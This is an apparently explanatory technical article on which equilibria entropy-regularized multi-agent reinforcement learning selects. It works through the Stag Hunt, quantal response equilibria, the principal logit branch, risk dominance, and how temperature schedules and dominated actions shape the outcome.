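# Which Equilibria Entropy-Regularized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Selects

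## Games with several equilibria, and what an entropy term changes

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn in a shared environment. Each agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that have earned high rewards. Researchers describe these situations with game theory because an action's reward depends on what the other agents do, and those agents are learning too.

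A game consists of a set of agents, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. A strategy, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy, is a rule for choosing among the actions. A pure strategy always picks the same action, and a mixed strategy picks at random with fixed probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The monograph *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) restates this in learning terms as the condition that one more step of policy improvement by any single agent changes nothing.

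Many games have several equilibria, some of which give the agents far lower rewards than others. Game theorists call the question of which one the agents reach the problem of equilibrium selection. Entropy regularization, a common technique in reinforcement learning, affects which one they reach. It adds a bonus to each agent's reward for keeping its choices random. Practitioners use the bonus mostly to keep agents exploring, but when several agents learn together, it also changes the game they are playing.

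### The Stag Hunt

Two hunters decide separately whether to hunt stag or hare. A stag takes two hunters to catch. A hunter can catch hare alone, though a little less of it when the other is after hare as well. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, study the game with these payoffs, the row hunter's first:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
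| Hare | 2, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Suppose the partner hunts stag with probability p. Hunting stag then pays 3p on average, and hunting hare pays 2p + 1.5(1 − p), or 1.5 + 0.5p. The two are equal at p = 0.6, and stag is the better choice only when p is higher.

The game has three equilibria. Both hunters can always hunt stag, or both can always hunt hare. In the third, each hunts stag with probability 0.6, which leaves the other indifferent between stag and hare and gives both an expected payoff of 1.8. This mixed equilibrium is fragile because if one hunter's probability rises slightly above 0.6, the other does best by always hunting stag, and if it falls slightly below, by always hunting hare.

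The stag hunt is difficult for a learner because the right action depends on what the partner does. If the partner plays stag, stag yields 3 and hare yields 2; if the partner plays hare, stag yields 0 and hare yields 1.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting yields more whatever the partner does, so a learner can find it without any theory of equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán, who draws this contrast with a slightly different stag hunt, calls the dependence on the partner the whole multi-agent problem.

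Two criteria rank the equilibria differently here. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every agent a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. In this game it is stag, which gives each agent 3, compared with 1.5 for hare. Risk dominance compares what the agents lose by deviating alone. A hunter who leaves the stag equilibrium loses 3 − 2 = 1, and one who leaves the hare equilibrium loses 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. In a two-action coordination game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of these losses over the two agents. The products are 1 for stag and 2.25 for hare, so hare is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action is more simply the best reply to a partner who picks each action with equal probability. Against such a partner, stag gives an expected payoff of 1.5 and hare gives 1.75.

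The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced both criteria, at first held that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium. In 1995, Harsanyi changed his mind and adopted risk dominance as the criterion instead.

Learners can end up hunting hare without an entropy term. Two agents that start out choosing at random each hunt stag half the time, but stag is the more rewarding choice only when the other agent hunts it with probability above 0.6. Each agent therefore shifts toward hare, which makes stag even less rewarding for the other. Since untrained policies are usually close to random, an experiment in which regularized agents settle on hare is weak evidence about the regularizer's effect unless it also includes unregularized agents with the same starting point.

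### Entropy and the logit response

The Shannon entropy of a policy π measures how random it is:

H(π) = − Σ π(a) ln π(a), summed over the actions a.

A pure strategy has zero entropy. With two actions, entropy is highest when both are equally likely, at ln 2, or about 0.693. A 60/40 split has entropy 0.673 and a 90/10 split has 0.325, so a mild preference barely lowers entropy, while near-certainty lowers it substantially.

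The entropy-regularized agent maximizes its expected payoff plus τ times its entropy:

Σ π(a) u(a) + τ H(π),

where u(a) is the expected payoff of action a against the other agents' current policies. The weight τ is the temperature. (Papers also write it α or δ, and work on deep reinforcement learning often calls it the entropy coefficient.) To find the best policy, write μ for the multiplier on the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

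u(a) − τ(ln π(a) + 1) − μ = 0.

Solving for π(a) and choosing μ so that the probabilities sum to one gives

π(a) = exp(u(a)/τ) / Σ exp(u(b)/τ), with the sum over all actions b.

This is the logit response, which machine learning researchers call the softmax. It gives every action some probability, because shifting probability to a poor action lowers expected payoff by a fixed amount per unit shifted, while the entropy gained per unit grows without limit as the action's probability approaches zero.

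Suppose the partner in the Stag Hunt hunts stag with probability 0.7. Hunting stag then has an expected payoff of 2.1 and hunting hare 1.85, so a payoff maximizer would always hunt stag. The logit response hunts stag with probability 0.56 at temperature τ = 1, 0.62 at τ = 0.5 and 0.92 at τ = 0.1. These probabilities depend only on the payoff difference divided by τ, so adding a constant to all payoffs changes nothing, while multiplying them by ten has the same effect as dividing τ by ten. An entropy coefficient of 0.05 may therefore be large in one environment and negligible in another.

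The entropy bonus also makes training curves harder to read, because lowering the temperature τ can reduce the regularized objective even as play improves. At the logit response, this objective equals τ ln Σ exp(u(a)/τ), which exceeds the best available payoff by up to τ times the logarithm of the number of actions. In Garrido-Merchán's example with three actions worth 1, 0.5 and 0, lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 reduces the objective from 1.68 to 1.0007, while the share of the time the agent picks the best action rises from about half to 99%.

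### Quantal response equilibrium

When every agent gives a logit response to the others, the result is a logit quantal response equilibrium, or QRE. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced the idea to describe people in laboratory experiments, who often miss the best action but tend to make mistakes that lose little payoff more often than mistakes that lose a lot. They proved that such an equilibrium always exists. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe a QRE as a fixed point of quantal responses, just as a Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of best responses. Their parameter is the precision λ = 1/τ, so high precision means low temperature.

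A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is exactly a Nash equilibrium of the game whose payoffs include the entropy bonus, so a regularized learner's randomness is optimal given what the designer has chosen to reward. When the same formula is used to model people, the randomness represents error or motives the experimenter cannot observe.

A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) need not be a Nash equilibrium of the original game. At τ = 1 the Stag Hunt has a single QRE, in which each agent hunts stag with probability 0.347. Against such a partner, the expected payoff is 1.04 for stag and 1.67 for hare, and the logit response to that difference is again 0.347. Each agent's expected payoff is 1.45, slightly less than if both always hunted hare. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because without the entropy term an agent could gain 0.22 by always hunting hare. At low enough temperatures the game has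 three QRE, one near each Nash equilibrium.

### Potential games

A game is a potential game if a single function, the potential, changes by exactly the amount any agent gains or loses when that agent alone changes its action. The Stag Hunt has a potential of 1 when both agents hunt stag, 1.5 when both hunt hare, and 0 when they choose differently. If they choose differently, the agent hunting hare can gain 1 by switching to stag, which raises the potential to 1, and the agent hunting stag can gain 1.5 by switching to hare, which raises it to 1.5.

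The potential is higher at hare-hare, although stag-stag gives each hunter twice the payoff. The potential tracks what an agent gains by changing only its own action, not how well the agents do together. When all agents share one payoff, as in a team, that payoff is a potential, so the potential is highest at the team's best outcome. In a two-action team game with two strict equilibria, the one with the higher payoff is therefore also risk-dominant. Experiments on cooperative tasks mostly use a shared reward, so they don't test the conflict between payoff and potential that makes the Stag Hunt hard.

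Leonardos and Piliouras show that the entropy terms preserve this structure. If both agents have temperature τ, the regularized game has a potential equal to the average of the original potential under the agents' policies plus τ times the sum of their entropies. For the Stag Hunt at τ = 1, this modified potential is 1 at stag-stag, 1.5 at hare-hare and 2.05 at the QRE. The entropy bonus gives the QRE, where both agents randomize, a higher potential than either pure equilibrium. Under the smooth learning rule Leonardos and Piliouras study, the modified potential rises until the agents reach a QRE.

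### Two kinds of entropy term

The Stag Hunt ends after one move, but in longer tasks entropy can be added in two ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, pushes the policy toward randomness in the states the agent visits, but gives an action no credit for leading to states where later choices will be random. The maximum-entropy objective does give that credit, because the agent maximizes the discounted sum over time of reward plus τ times the entropy of its policy (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Soft actor-critic is the best-known algorithm of this type. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, demonstrate the difference with a single agent in a corridor of five positions, where each step gives a reward of −0.05 until the agent reaches the far end. With an entropy weight of 0.2, random movement initially earns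 a bonus of about 0.14 a step, so the agent gains a net 0.09 a step by wandering and nothing more once it finishes. Soft actor-critic with that fixed weight hardly ever learned to finish, but it did well once they confined entropy to the policy update. The two methods coincide in a one-move game, as Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) note in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, but they can favor different equilibria in longer games.

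*Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) starts from a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's policy departs from a reference policy. If the reference policy chooses uniformly at random, the penalty is the ordinary entropy bonus up to a constant. Entropy regularization therefore pulls the agent's policy toward uniform random choice, and a designer can pull it toward a different policy by changing the reference.

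### Four meanings of "selected"

Researchers use the word "select" for several different things, and a result about one of them may not carry over to the others.

At a high enough temperature, a game may have only one equilibrium left, as the Stag Hunt does at τ = 1. Forkel and colleagues prove that for every game in a broad class of cooperative games, there is a finite temperature above which an idealized policy-gradient method with a PPO-style entropy bonus reaches the same joint policy from every starting point. The theorem does not establish that the agents play well at that temperature, and the policy they reach may be close to random.

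Annealing, which means lowering the temperature during training, raises a different question, which is where the agents end up once the entropy term is gone. McKelvey and Palfrey show that in almost all games a curve of logit QRE leads to one Nash equilibrium as the noise goes to zero, but actual learners may leave that curve or start somewhere else. Leonardos and Piliouras therefore study the learners themselves. In their Stag Hunt simulation, two agents start near the stag equilibrium, raise their exploration and then reduce it to zero, and end at the hare equilibrium.

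Other models never remove the noise, so agents keep making occasional mistakes and play keeps moving between equilibria. The theory then selects the state where play spends most of its time. A state is called stochastically stable if the share of time play spends there does not go to zero as the noise does. The evidence for this kind of selection is a calculation of long-run frequencies. Even an exact calculation can be a poor guide to a training run of ordinary length, because the expected time for play to leave the less favored equilibrium may be far longer than the run.

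The last usage is closest to practice. A training run starts from random initial weights and ends in a convention, one of several self-consistent ways of coordinating, each of which works only if the partners share it. Another run of the same program may end in a different one. Only repeated training can show how often each convention turns up, and the frequencies depend on the whole setup, including the network architecture and learning rate as well as the temperature.

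### Three meanings of "bad"

The term "bad equilibrium" is also ambiguous. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) use it in *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* to mean an equilibrium with a low payoff for the team. In their example, two agents each choose among three actions and share the reward. There are three equilibria, in which both agents choose the same action, with rewards of 5, 10 and 20. If each agent initially chooses the action for the 5-reward equilibrium with probability 0.6, two standard algorithms settle on that equilibrium. The equilibrium in which both players hunt hare is also bad in the sense that it has a low payoff for the team.

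In competitive games, the important measure is exploitability, which is how much a player could gain by switching from its current strategy to the best reply. In matching pennies, one player wins a unit from the other if two coins match and loses a unit if they differ. If the player who wants mismatches shows heads 70% of the time, an opponent who always shows heads wins 0.4 units a round on average. Showing heads half the time would reduce that average loss to zero. Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game has the same value, so the concern is whether the agents have reached one. Exploitability should be measured with the original payoffs, without the entropy bonus, because no player at a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) can gain by deviating when the bonus is counted. Low exploitability doesn't imply a good joint outcome. In Garrido-Merchán's version of the prisoner's dilemma,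 mutual cooperation gives each agent a payoff of 3, but either could gain 2 more by defecting, while mutual defection gives each a payoff of only 1 and neither can gain by switching.

A convention can also be bad because outsiders do not share it. Forkel and colleagues describe a team game with three actions. A pair scores 2 if both agents pick the first action or both pick the second, −2 if one picks the first and the other picks the second, and 1 if at least one picks the third. Agents that train together can learn to match on the first action or on the second, for a self-play return of 2. The two conventions are symmetric, so separate training runs will divide between them. When agents from different runs are paired, their score, called the cross-play return, is 2 if their conventions agree and −2 if they clash, which averages 0 over a large population. Agents that always choose the third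 action score 1 with any partner. That makes it the best of the three pure equilibria for agents that must work with strangers, even though it has the lowest self-play return.

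## Which equilibrium remains as the entropy term is reduced

As the temperature τ falls toward zero, the single quantal response equilibrium (QRE) that the Stag Hunt has at τ = 1 changes gradually into the hare equilibrium, one of the three it has at low temperatures. In other games, this process can lead to the best equilibrium or a mediocre one. The result depends only on the payoffs and the regularizer, so it can be computed before choosing a learning algorithm. Adding an action that no sensible agent would use can change which equilibrium is selected.

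### Why only one equilibrium exists at high temperature

A QRE is a set of policies that the logit response maps to itself. If a hunter's partner hunts stag with probability x, stag pays 2.5x − 1.5 more than hare, and the hunter's logit response is to hunt stag with probability

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2.5x − 1.5)/τ)).

At high temperature this response hardly depends on x. Its slope is 2.5 s(x)(1 − s(x))/τ, which is at most 0.625/τ because s(1 − s) is at most 1/4. When τ is above 0.625, the slope is below 1 everywhere, so the map is a contraction, meaning that it always brings two different values of x closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application converges to that point from any starting value.

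McKelvey and Palfrey used this argument for the logit response in any finite game, and Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, extended it to other response rules. If the response changes by at most S per unit change in payoff divided by τ, and payoffs change by at most T per unit change in the other agents' probabilities, then the map is a contraction whenever τ exceeds S times T. This bound is conservative, since the Stag Hunt keeps a single QRE down to τ of about 0.363, well below the bound of 0.625.

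Uniqueness also depends on the regularizer. Zhang constructs a response rule that is infinitely steep where two actions have equal payoffs, so even a tiny payoff difference noticeably shifts behavior. When two agents use this rule and each gets a payoff of 1 for matching, they have three QRE at any temperature, however high.

### The principal branch

A game's QREs satisfy one equation for each free probability, and the temperature is one extra unknown, so the QREs normally form curves when plotted against temperature. For almost all games, these curves are smooth and never cross or stop partway. Only one curve starts at uniform random play at infinite temperature, because the QRE is unique there, and that curve must continue to zero temperature.

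The curve of quantal response equilibria (QREs) must end at a Nash equilibrium. At a QRE, an action whose expected payoff is d lower than another's has exp(−d/τ) times the other's probability, so agents stop using inferior actions as τ goes to zero. McKelvey and Palfrey called the curve the principal branch and its endpoint the limiting logit equilibrium. They later extended the construction to games with several successive moves. Zhang (2016) showed in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games* that a unique branch also exists for a broad class of smooth response rules that assign higher probability to better actions and, as the noise vanishes, none to inferior ones.

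"Almost all" means that a game with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution would be an exception with probability zero. But people don't draw payoffs at random, and symmetric games are often exceptions. If two agents each earn 1 for choosing different actions and 0 otherwise, uniform play is a QRE at every temperature. The branch splits at τ = 0.5, and tracing it from there can lead to any of the game's three Nash equilibria. The same happens when the agents earn 1 for matching on either of two interchangeable actions, so the theory doesn't select a convention even in the simplest case.

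One remedy is to follow only the QRE in which all agents use the same policy. In almost all symmetric games, these lead to a unique endpoint, which may be a mixed equilibrium. In the three-player game studied in *Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (Kets and Voorneveld, 2007), each player wants to choose the less popular of two options. The limits of the game's logit QRE include the equilibrium in which all three choose at random.

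The remaining QRE lie on other curves, each of which connects two Nash equilibria, as Bland and Turocy (2024) explain in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*. Along each curve, the temperature rises from zero at one equilibrium to a turning point, then falls back to zero at the other. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) reports that extra QRE can also appear at intermediate temperatures in games with only one Nash equilibrium, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

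The principal branch can have turning points too. Turocy (2005), in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, developed a numerical method for following the branch. At a turning point, the QRE merges with a neighboring one, and both disappear at lower temperatures. To stay on the branch, one has to raise the temperature for a while before lowering it again. Agents that only lower the temperature would find no equilibrium nearby and would have to jump to a distant one. The branch has finitely many turning points, so there are none below some temperature.

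### The Stag Hunt branch ends at hare

In the Stag Hunt, both hunters hunt stag with the same probability at every QRE. A hunter's logit response rises with the partner's probability of hunting stag, so if one hunter had the higher probability, the other would have the stronger reason to hunt stag, which is a contradiction. The QRE are therefore the solutions of x = s(x). Solving this equation for the temperature gives

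τ = (2.5x − 1.5) / ln(x/(1 − x)).

The principal branch starts at x = 1/2 when the temperature is infinite. It cannot equal 1/2 at any finite temperature, because hunting hare yields 0.25 more than hunting stag against a partner who hunts stag half the time, so the logit response is below 1/2. The branch therefore drops below 1/2 near its start and stays below it. The only Nash equilibrium in that range is the one in which both players hunt hare.

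The formula also locates the other QRE. Between x = 0.5 and x = 0.6 it gives a negative temperature, so no QRE exist there. Above x = 0.6, the temperature rises from zero to a maximum of about 0.363 at x = 0.82, then falls back to zero as x approaches 1. The stag equilibrium and the mixed equilibrium are therefore the two ends of a single curve, and neither has a QRE near it when τ is above about 0.363. The table gives the probability of hunting stag at each QRE.

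| Temperature τ | Principal branch | Other QRE |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.455 | none |
| 1 | 0.347 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.064 | none |
| 0.363 | 0.018 | 0.82 (the turning point) |
| 0.2 | 0.0006 | 0.65 and 0.993 |

When the temperature becomes low enough for a stag QRE to exist, agents on the principal branch already hunt stag less than 2% of the time. Slower cooling would not lead them to the stag QRE, because the branch never comes near it.

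### When the limit is the risk-dominant equilibrium

Hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium of the Stag Hunt, but the principal branch does not lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium in every two-player, two-action game. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016) proved this in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, contradicting Turocy's statement that it does. Both papers start from uniform play and study the same kind of game. Zhang's thesis traces the disagreement to Turocy's proof, which assumed that the selected action is the better reply to a random partner for both agents. Risk dominance requires only a larger product of the losses from deviating alone, which is possible even if one agent would choose the other action against a random partner.

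The two conditions coincide in symmetric games, so Turocy's conclusion holds there. They can come apart when one agent has more at stake, as in this game:

| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Second | 0, 0 | 26, 3 |

Both agents receive zero when their actions differ, so each agent's payoff at an equilibrium is also its loss from deviating. The products of these losses are 14 × 7 = 98 for the first action and 26 × 3 = 78 for the second, so the first equilibrium is risk-dominant. The logit branch nevertheless ends at the second. Against a random partner, the row agent gains 6 by choosing the second action, while the column agent gains only 2 by choosing the first. At τ = 10, the row agent chooses the first action 37% of the time and the column agent 52%. As the temperature falls, the row agent shifts toward the second action and the column agent follows. At τ = 5,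 they choose the first action 14% and 42% of the time, respectively.

Zhang proves that an equilibrium is the limit if it has both the larger product and the larger sum of deviation losses. When the sum of an agent's two deviation losses is the same for both agents, the product alone determines the limit. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, reached essentially the same result as Zhang and Hofbauer by a different method. They mapped the set of all QRE that can arise from response rules that treat agents and actions symmetrically. Under certain conditions on the payoffs, this set connects uniform play to only one Nash equilibrium, which must then be the limit for the logit response and every other rule in the class.

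In teams with only two actions, the better of two strict equilibria is always risk-dominant and also has the larger sum, so the branch ends at the team's best outcome.

### Unequal temperatures

The logit response depends only on payoff differences divided by temperature, so the agents' relative stakes and relative temperatures affect equilibrium selection in the same way. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2018) analyzes this for two-action coordination games by fixing one agent's temperature and lowering the other's from infinity.

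If the column agent's temperature τ is held fixed in the game above, its value determines which equilibrium is reached as the row agent cools. While the row agent is still choosing at random, the column agent prefers the first action by 2 and picks it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2/τ)). The row agent prefers the first action only if the column agent picks it more than 65% of the time, which requires τ to be below 2/ln(26/14), or about 3.23. As the row agent cools, the branch leads to the first action if τ is below this threshold and to the second if τ is above it. A designer can therefore reach either equilibrium by choosing whose play becomes predictable first. Yang and colleagues cool the row agent to zero before lowering the column agent's temperature, because the opposite order could undo the selection.

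The threshold exists only when the agents prefer different actions against a random partner. In the Stag Hunt both prefer hare, so the branch ends at hare for any pair of temperatures.

### A logarithmic term instead of entropy

Another way to reward randomness, besides Shannon entropy, is to add τ Σ ln π(a), which is τ times the sum of the logarithms of the action probabilities. This term goes to minus infinity as any probability goes to zero, so it keeps rare actions much more likely than entropy does. At low temperature, an action whose payoff is d below the best has a probability of roughly τ/d, whereas under entropy its probability shrinks like exp(−d/τ).

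Zhang and Hofbauer found an exact rule for two-player, two-action coordination games with the logarithmic term. The branch ends at the equilibrium where the square roots of the players' deviation losses have the larger sum. In the example above, the sums are √14 + √7 = 6.39 for the first equilibrium and √26 + √3 = 6.83 for the second, so the branch again ends at the second.

The choice between the two regularizers makes very little difference in games like this one. If the column agent's payoffs are fixed at 7 and 3 and the row agent's two payoffs sum to 40, the logit branch switches to the second equilibrium when the row agent's payoff for the second action rises past 24.02, and the logarithmic branch switches at 24.06. Risk dominance would not switch until 28. Zhang compared six regularizers and noise distributions, including normal and much heavier-tailed noise, and found that the boundary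 between the two outcomes hardly moved. For two actions, the square-root rule is therefore a good approximation to what entropy regularization selects.

Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, extend the rule to any number of actions. They consider pure coordination games, in which player i earns a positive payoff a(i, j) if everyone chooses action j, and everyone earns zero otherwise. They prove that with two players, the branch from uniform play ends at the action j with the largest √a(1, j) + √a(2, j), if there is no tie.

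The proof reduces the whole equilibrium to one number per action. Let U(j) be the probability that everyone chooses action j, divided by τ. The conditions for an optimal policy imply that player i chooses action j with a probability proportional to 1 + a(i, j)U(j). Multiplying these probabilities over the players shows that the quantity

f(j) = U(j) / Π (1 + a(i, j)U(j)), with the product over all players i,

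has the same value for every action. As U(j) grows from zero, f(j) rises to a single peak and then falls back toward zero.

At high temperature, every U(j) is small and every action is on the rising side of its peak. Along the branch from there, the common value rises until it reaches the lowest peak. It cannot rise further, because the action with that peak cannot reach a higher value. That action's U keeps growing past the peak while the common value falls, and every other action moves back down its rising side toward zero. In the limit, everyone chooses the action with the lowest peak. With two players, the height of the peak is 1/(√a(1, j) + √a(2, j))², so the action with the lowest peak is the one with the largest sum of square roots.

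With three players, the height of an action's peak no longer depends only on the sum of the square roots of its payoffs. In Dong and Zhang's counterexample, one action pays the players 16, 1 and 1, and the other pays each of them 4.41. The sum is 6 for the first action and 6.3 for the second, which favors the second. But the first action has the lower peak, 0.03340 compared with 0.03359, so the branch leads to it. Two of the three players then earn less than a quarter of what the second action would give them.

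If one action gives every player a higher reward than any other, it always has the lowest peak. Suppose a team receives 5, 10 or 20 depending on which of three actions its players match on, and nothing for a mismatch. From a uniform start, it would therefore reach the action that gives 20. Dong and Zhang's proof relies on mismatches giving exactly zero reward and on the logarithmic term, and they do not claim the square-root rule for the logit response with many actions.

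### Games with more actions

For the logit response in symmetric two-player games, Zhang's thesis gives a sufficient condition for the branch to end at a particular equilibrium. Suppose one action has a higher expected payoff than each other action whenever the partner randomizes equally over a set of actions containing the two being compared. If both players choosing that action is also a Nash equilibrium, the branch ends there. In a two-player team game that rewards only matching actions, the best action meets this condition, so entropy and the logarithmic term both lead to the best outcome.

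Partial rewards for mismatches can change this. Zhang computed the limit for a symmetric game with these payoffs to the row player:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Second | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The payoff table is symmetric, so both agents always receive the same payoff. In this team game, the best outcome is for both to choose the first action, which earns each of them 6. The logit branch instead ends with both choosing the second action, where each earns 5. Against a random partner, the third action earns 3 on average and the other two earn 2.67, so both agents initially favor the third. This makes the second action more rewarding than the first. The first action becomes less likely, and the second then overtakes the third.

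Many experiments give agents a shared reward, but this example shows that with three or more actions, a shared reward does not guarantee that gradually removing the entropy term leads to the team's best equilibrium. In the same game, the first action is the best reply whenever the partner uses it at least half the time. Several other theories of equilibrium selection, including some models of long-run noisy play, would select it for that reason.

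Even an action that agents should never use can change the limit. An action is strictly dominated if some other action pays more whatever the partner does. Zhang proves that in a symmetric two-player game, adding one suitable dominated action can make any strict symmetric Nash equilibrium the limit. The construction is easy to apply to the Stag Hunt. These are the row player's payoffs after adding a third action, and the column player's mirror them:

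| | Stag | Hare | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Hare | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Third | 2 | −1 | 5 |

Stag pays 1 more than the third action against every choice by the partner. But at high temperature, agents still choose the third action about a third of the time, and stag does very well against it. Against a random partner, stag now pays 3, the third action 2 and hare 1.17. Hare is therefore less probable than the third action at the start of the branch. It stays less probable because, if the two had the same probability, the third action would pay more and the logit response would make it more probable. Since stag dominates the third action, the third action's probability goes to zero as the temperature does. Hare's probability must then go to zero too, so the branch ends at stag.

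A dominated action can also lead the branch to a worse equilibrium. In a game from Zhang's thesis, each agent receives 5 if both choose the first of two actions and 4 if both choose the second. The branch leads to the first. When Zhang adds a dominated third action against which the second does well, the branch leads to the second. An environment's action list, often chosen for engineering convenience, can therefore affect which equilibrium an entropy bonus favors.

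### Following the branch in large games

The standard tool for tracing the branch in small games is Gambit, a game theory package that uses Turocy's method. This method takes a short step along the curve's tangent, then corrects the result with Newton's method. It can follow the curve around turning points because it measures progress along the curve instead of by temperature. The slowest part is computing how each action's payoff depends on the probability of every other action, which requires going through the game's possible outcomes.

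That becomes impractical in large games. A game with seven players and 21 actions each has about 1.8 billion outcomes, each with seven payoffs. *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues, 2022) introduces ADIDAS, a method for games of this size. It starts from uniform play at very high temperature, then alternates between lowering the temperature slightly and adjusting the policies by gradient descent. The adjustment reduces the total amount the players could gain by switching to their best replies, counting the entropy bonus. That total is zero exactly at a QRE, so each round brings play back to the branch before the temperature is lowered again.

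ADIDAS estimates the gradients from sampled play, without the full table of payoffs. Sampling introduces a bias, because a best reply to one sampled action can be a poor reply to the opponent's policy. In an example from the paper, the first of three actions is best on average but is not the best reply to any single action of the opponent, so an agent that best-responds to single samples would never choose it. The entropy term reduces this bias, because the logit response to a single sample still gives the first action a probability of 0.26 at τ = 1 and 0.34 at τ = 10.

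Gemp and colleagues prove that a simpler version of the method, with exact gradients, converges to the limiting logit equilibrium. The proof assumes that the branch neither splits nor turns back, that the QRE moves only a limited distance with each change in temperature, and that gradient descent finds the QRE when started nearby. Convergence is not guaranteed with sampled gradients. In experiments, the method found approximate equilibria in games far larger than earlier algorithms could handle, including one in which each of the seven players in the board game Diplomacy chooses among 21 trained bots.

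### Whether learners follow the branch

ADIDAS stays close to the principal branch because it is designed to re-solve for the equilibrium after every change in temperature. Ordinary learning agents each update their own policy from their own rewards, and the proofs about the principal branch don't cover that process.

Even the most direct method, repeatedly applying the logit response, can fail to find a QRE. Bland and Turocy note that it is sure to work only when the temperature is high enough for the map to be a contraction. In the earlier example, where two agents each earn 1 for choosing different actions, uniform play is the only QRE at τ = 0.25 in which both use the same policy. If both start by choosing the first action 60% of the time and then respond simultaneously to each other's last policy, they both switch to favoring the second action, then favor the first more strongly than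 before. They end up alternating together between choosing the first action about 2% and 98% of the time. Agents that adjust in smaller steps may avoid this cycle, so the outcome depends on the learning rule.

Which equilibrium remains also depends on the starting policies. If two hunters both hunt stag 95% of the time at τ = 0.2, repeated logit responses take them to a nearby QRE where they hunt stag 99.3% of the time. On the principal branch at that temperature, they hunt stag 0.06% of the time. The branch's prediction of hare applies only to agents that begin near uniform play and stay near equilibrium as they cool, or that heat up past τ = 0.363 on the way.

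## What smooth learning dynamics converge to, and how the temperature schedule decides it

Learning agents usually adjust their policies a little at a time instead of jumping to the logit response. In potential games, small enough steps bring them to a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), but it may be a poor one. Which QRE they reach depends on where they start and on how the temperature τ changes during training. Two agents that start at the stag equilibrium of the Stag Hunt can stay there if the temperature remains low, but can leave it permanently if the temperature rises too far during training.

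### One update behind three algorithms

Smooth Q-learning, entropy-regularized natural policy gradient and entropic mirror descent come from different literatures, but all three change a policy by the same rule:

π′(a) ∝ π(a)^(1 − ητ) · exp(η u(a)).

Here π is the agent's current policy, π′ is its next one, u(a) is the expected payoff of action a against the other agents' current policies, and η is the step size. The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to sum to one.

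A Q-learning agent estimates the payoff Q(a) of each action a. Each round it updates the estimate to (1 − α)Q(a) + αu(a), where u(a) is the latest payoff, and it chooses actions with probability π(a) proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ). Substituting the new estimate into that formula gives π(a)^(1 − α) · exp(αu(a)/τ), up to a constant, which is the rule above with α = ητ. The match is exact only if the agent updates every action with its expected payoff, but an ordinary Q-learner sees a payoff only for the action it took. Leonardos and Piliouras therefore assume that agents play many rounds between policy changes, and they study the continuous-time limit, which they call smooth Q-learning.

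Natural policy gradient stores a score for each action and chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. It updates the scores along the gradient of the regularized payoff, corrected for how strongly each score affects the policy. The corrected step adds η(u(a) − τ ln π(a)) to each score, apart from a constant shared by all actions, and taking exponentials gives the same rule as before.

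In entropic mirror descent, the agent picks the policy π′ that maximizes

η Σ π′(a)(u(a) − τ ln π(a)) − KL(π′‖π),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The first term favors actions that raise the regularized payoff, and the second penalizes moving far in one step. The solution is once more the same rule.

The new policy is a weighted geometric average of the current policy and the logit response, with weight ητ on the logit response. When ητ = 1, the agent switches entirely to the logit response. This is why the two agents in the earlier game, who each earn 1 for choosing different actions, alternated together between choosing the first action 2% and 98% of the time at τ = 0.25. With η = 0.5 and the same τ, the weight is an eighth. If both agents again start by choosing the first action 60% of the time, they move to 56% on the next round and then settle at 50%.

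### Why the agents climb a modified potential

The regularized value of an action a is g(a) = u(a) − τ ln π(a). As the steps become very small, the shared rule changes the probability of action a at the rate π(a)(g(a) − ḡ), where ḡ is the average of g under the agent's policy. Each agent therefore shifts probability toward actions whose regularized value is above average.

In a potential game, the modified potential is

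Φ_τ = Φ + Σ τᵢ H(πᵢ), summed over the agents i,

where Φ is the average of the original potential under the agents' policies. If one agent shifts a little probability from one action to another, Φ_τ changes in proportion to the difference in g. The original potential supplies the difference in payoff, and the entropy supplies the difference in −τ ln π. Combining this with the learning equation shows that Φ_τ rises at the rate

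Σ Σ πᵢ(a)(gᵢ(a) − ḡᵢ)², summed over agents and their actions.

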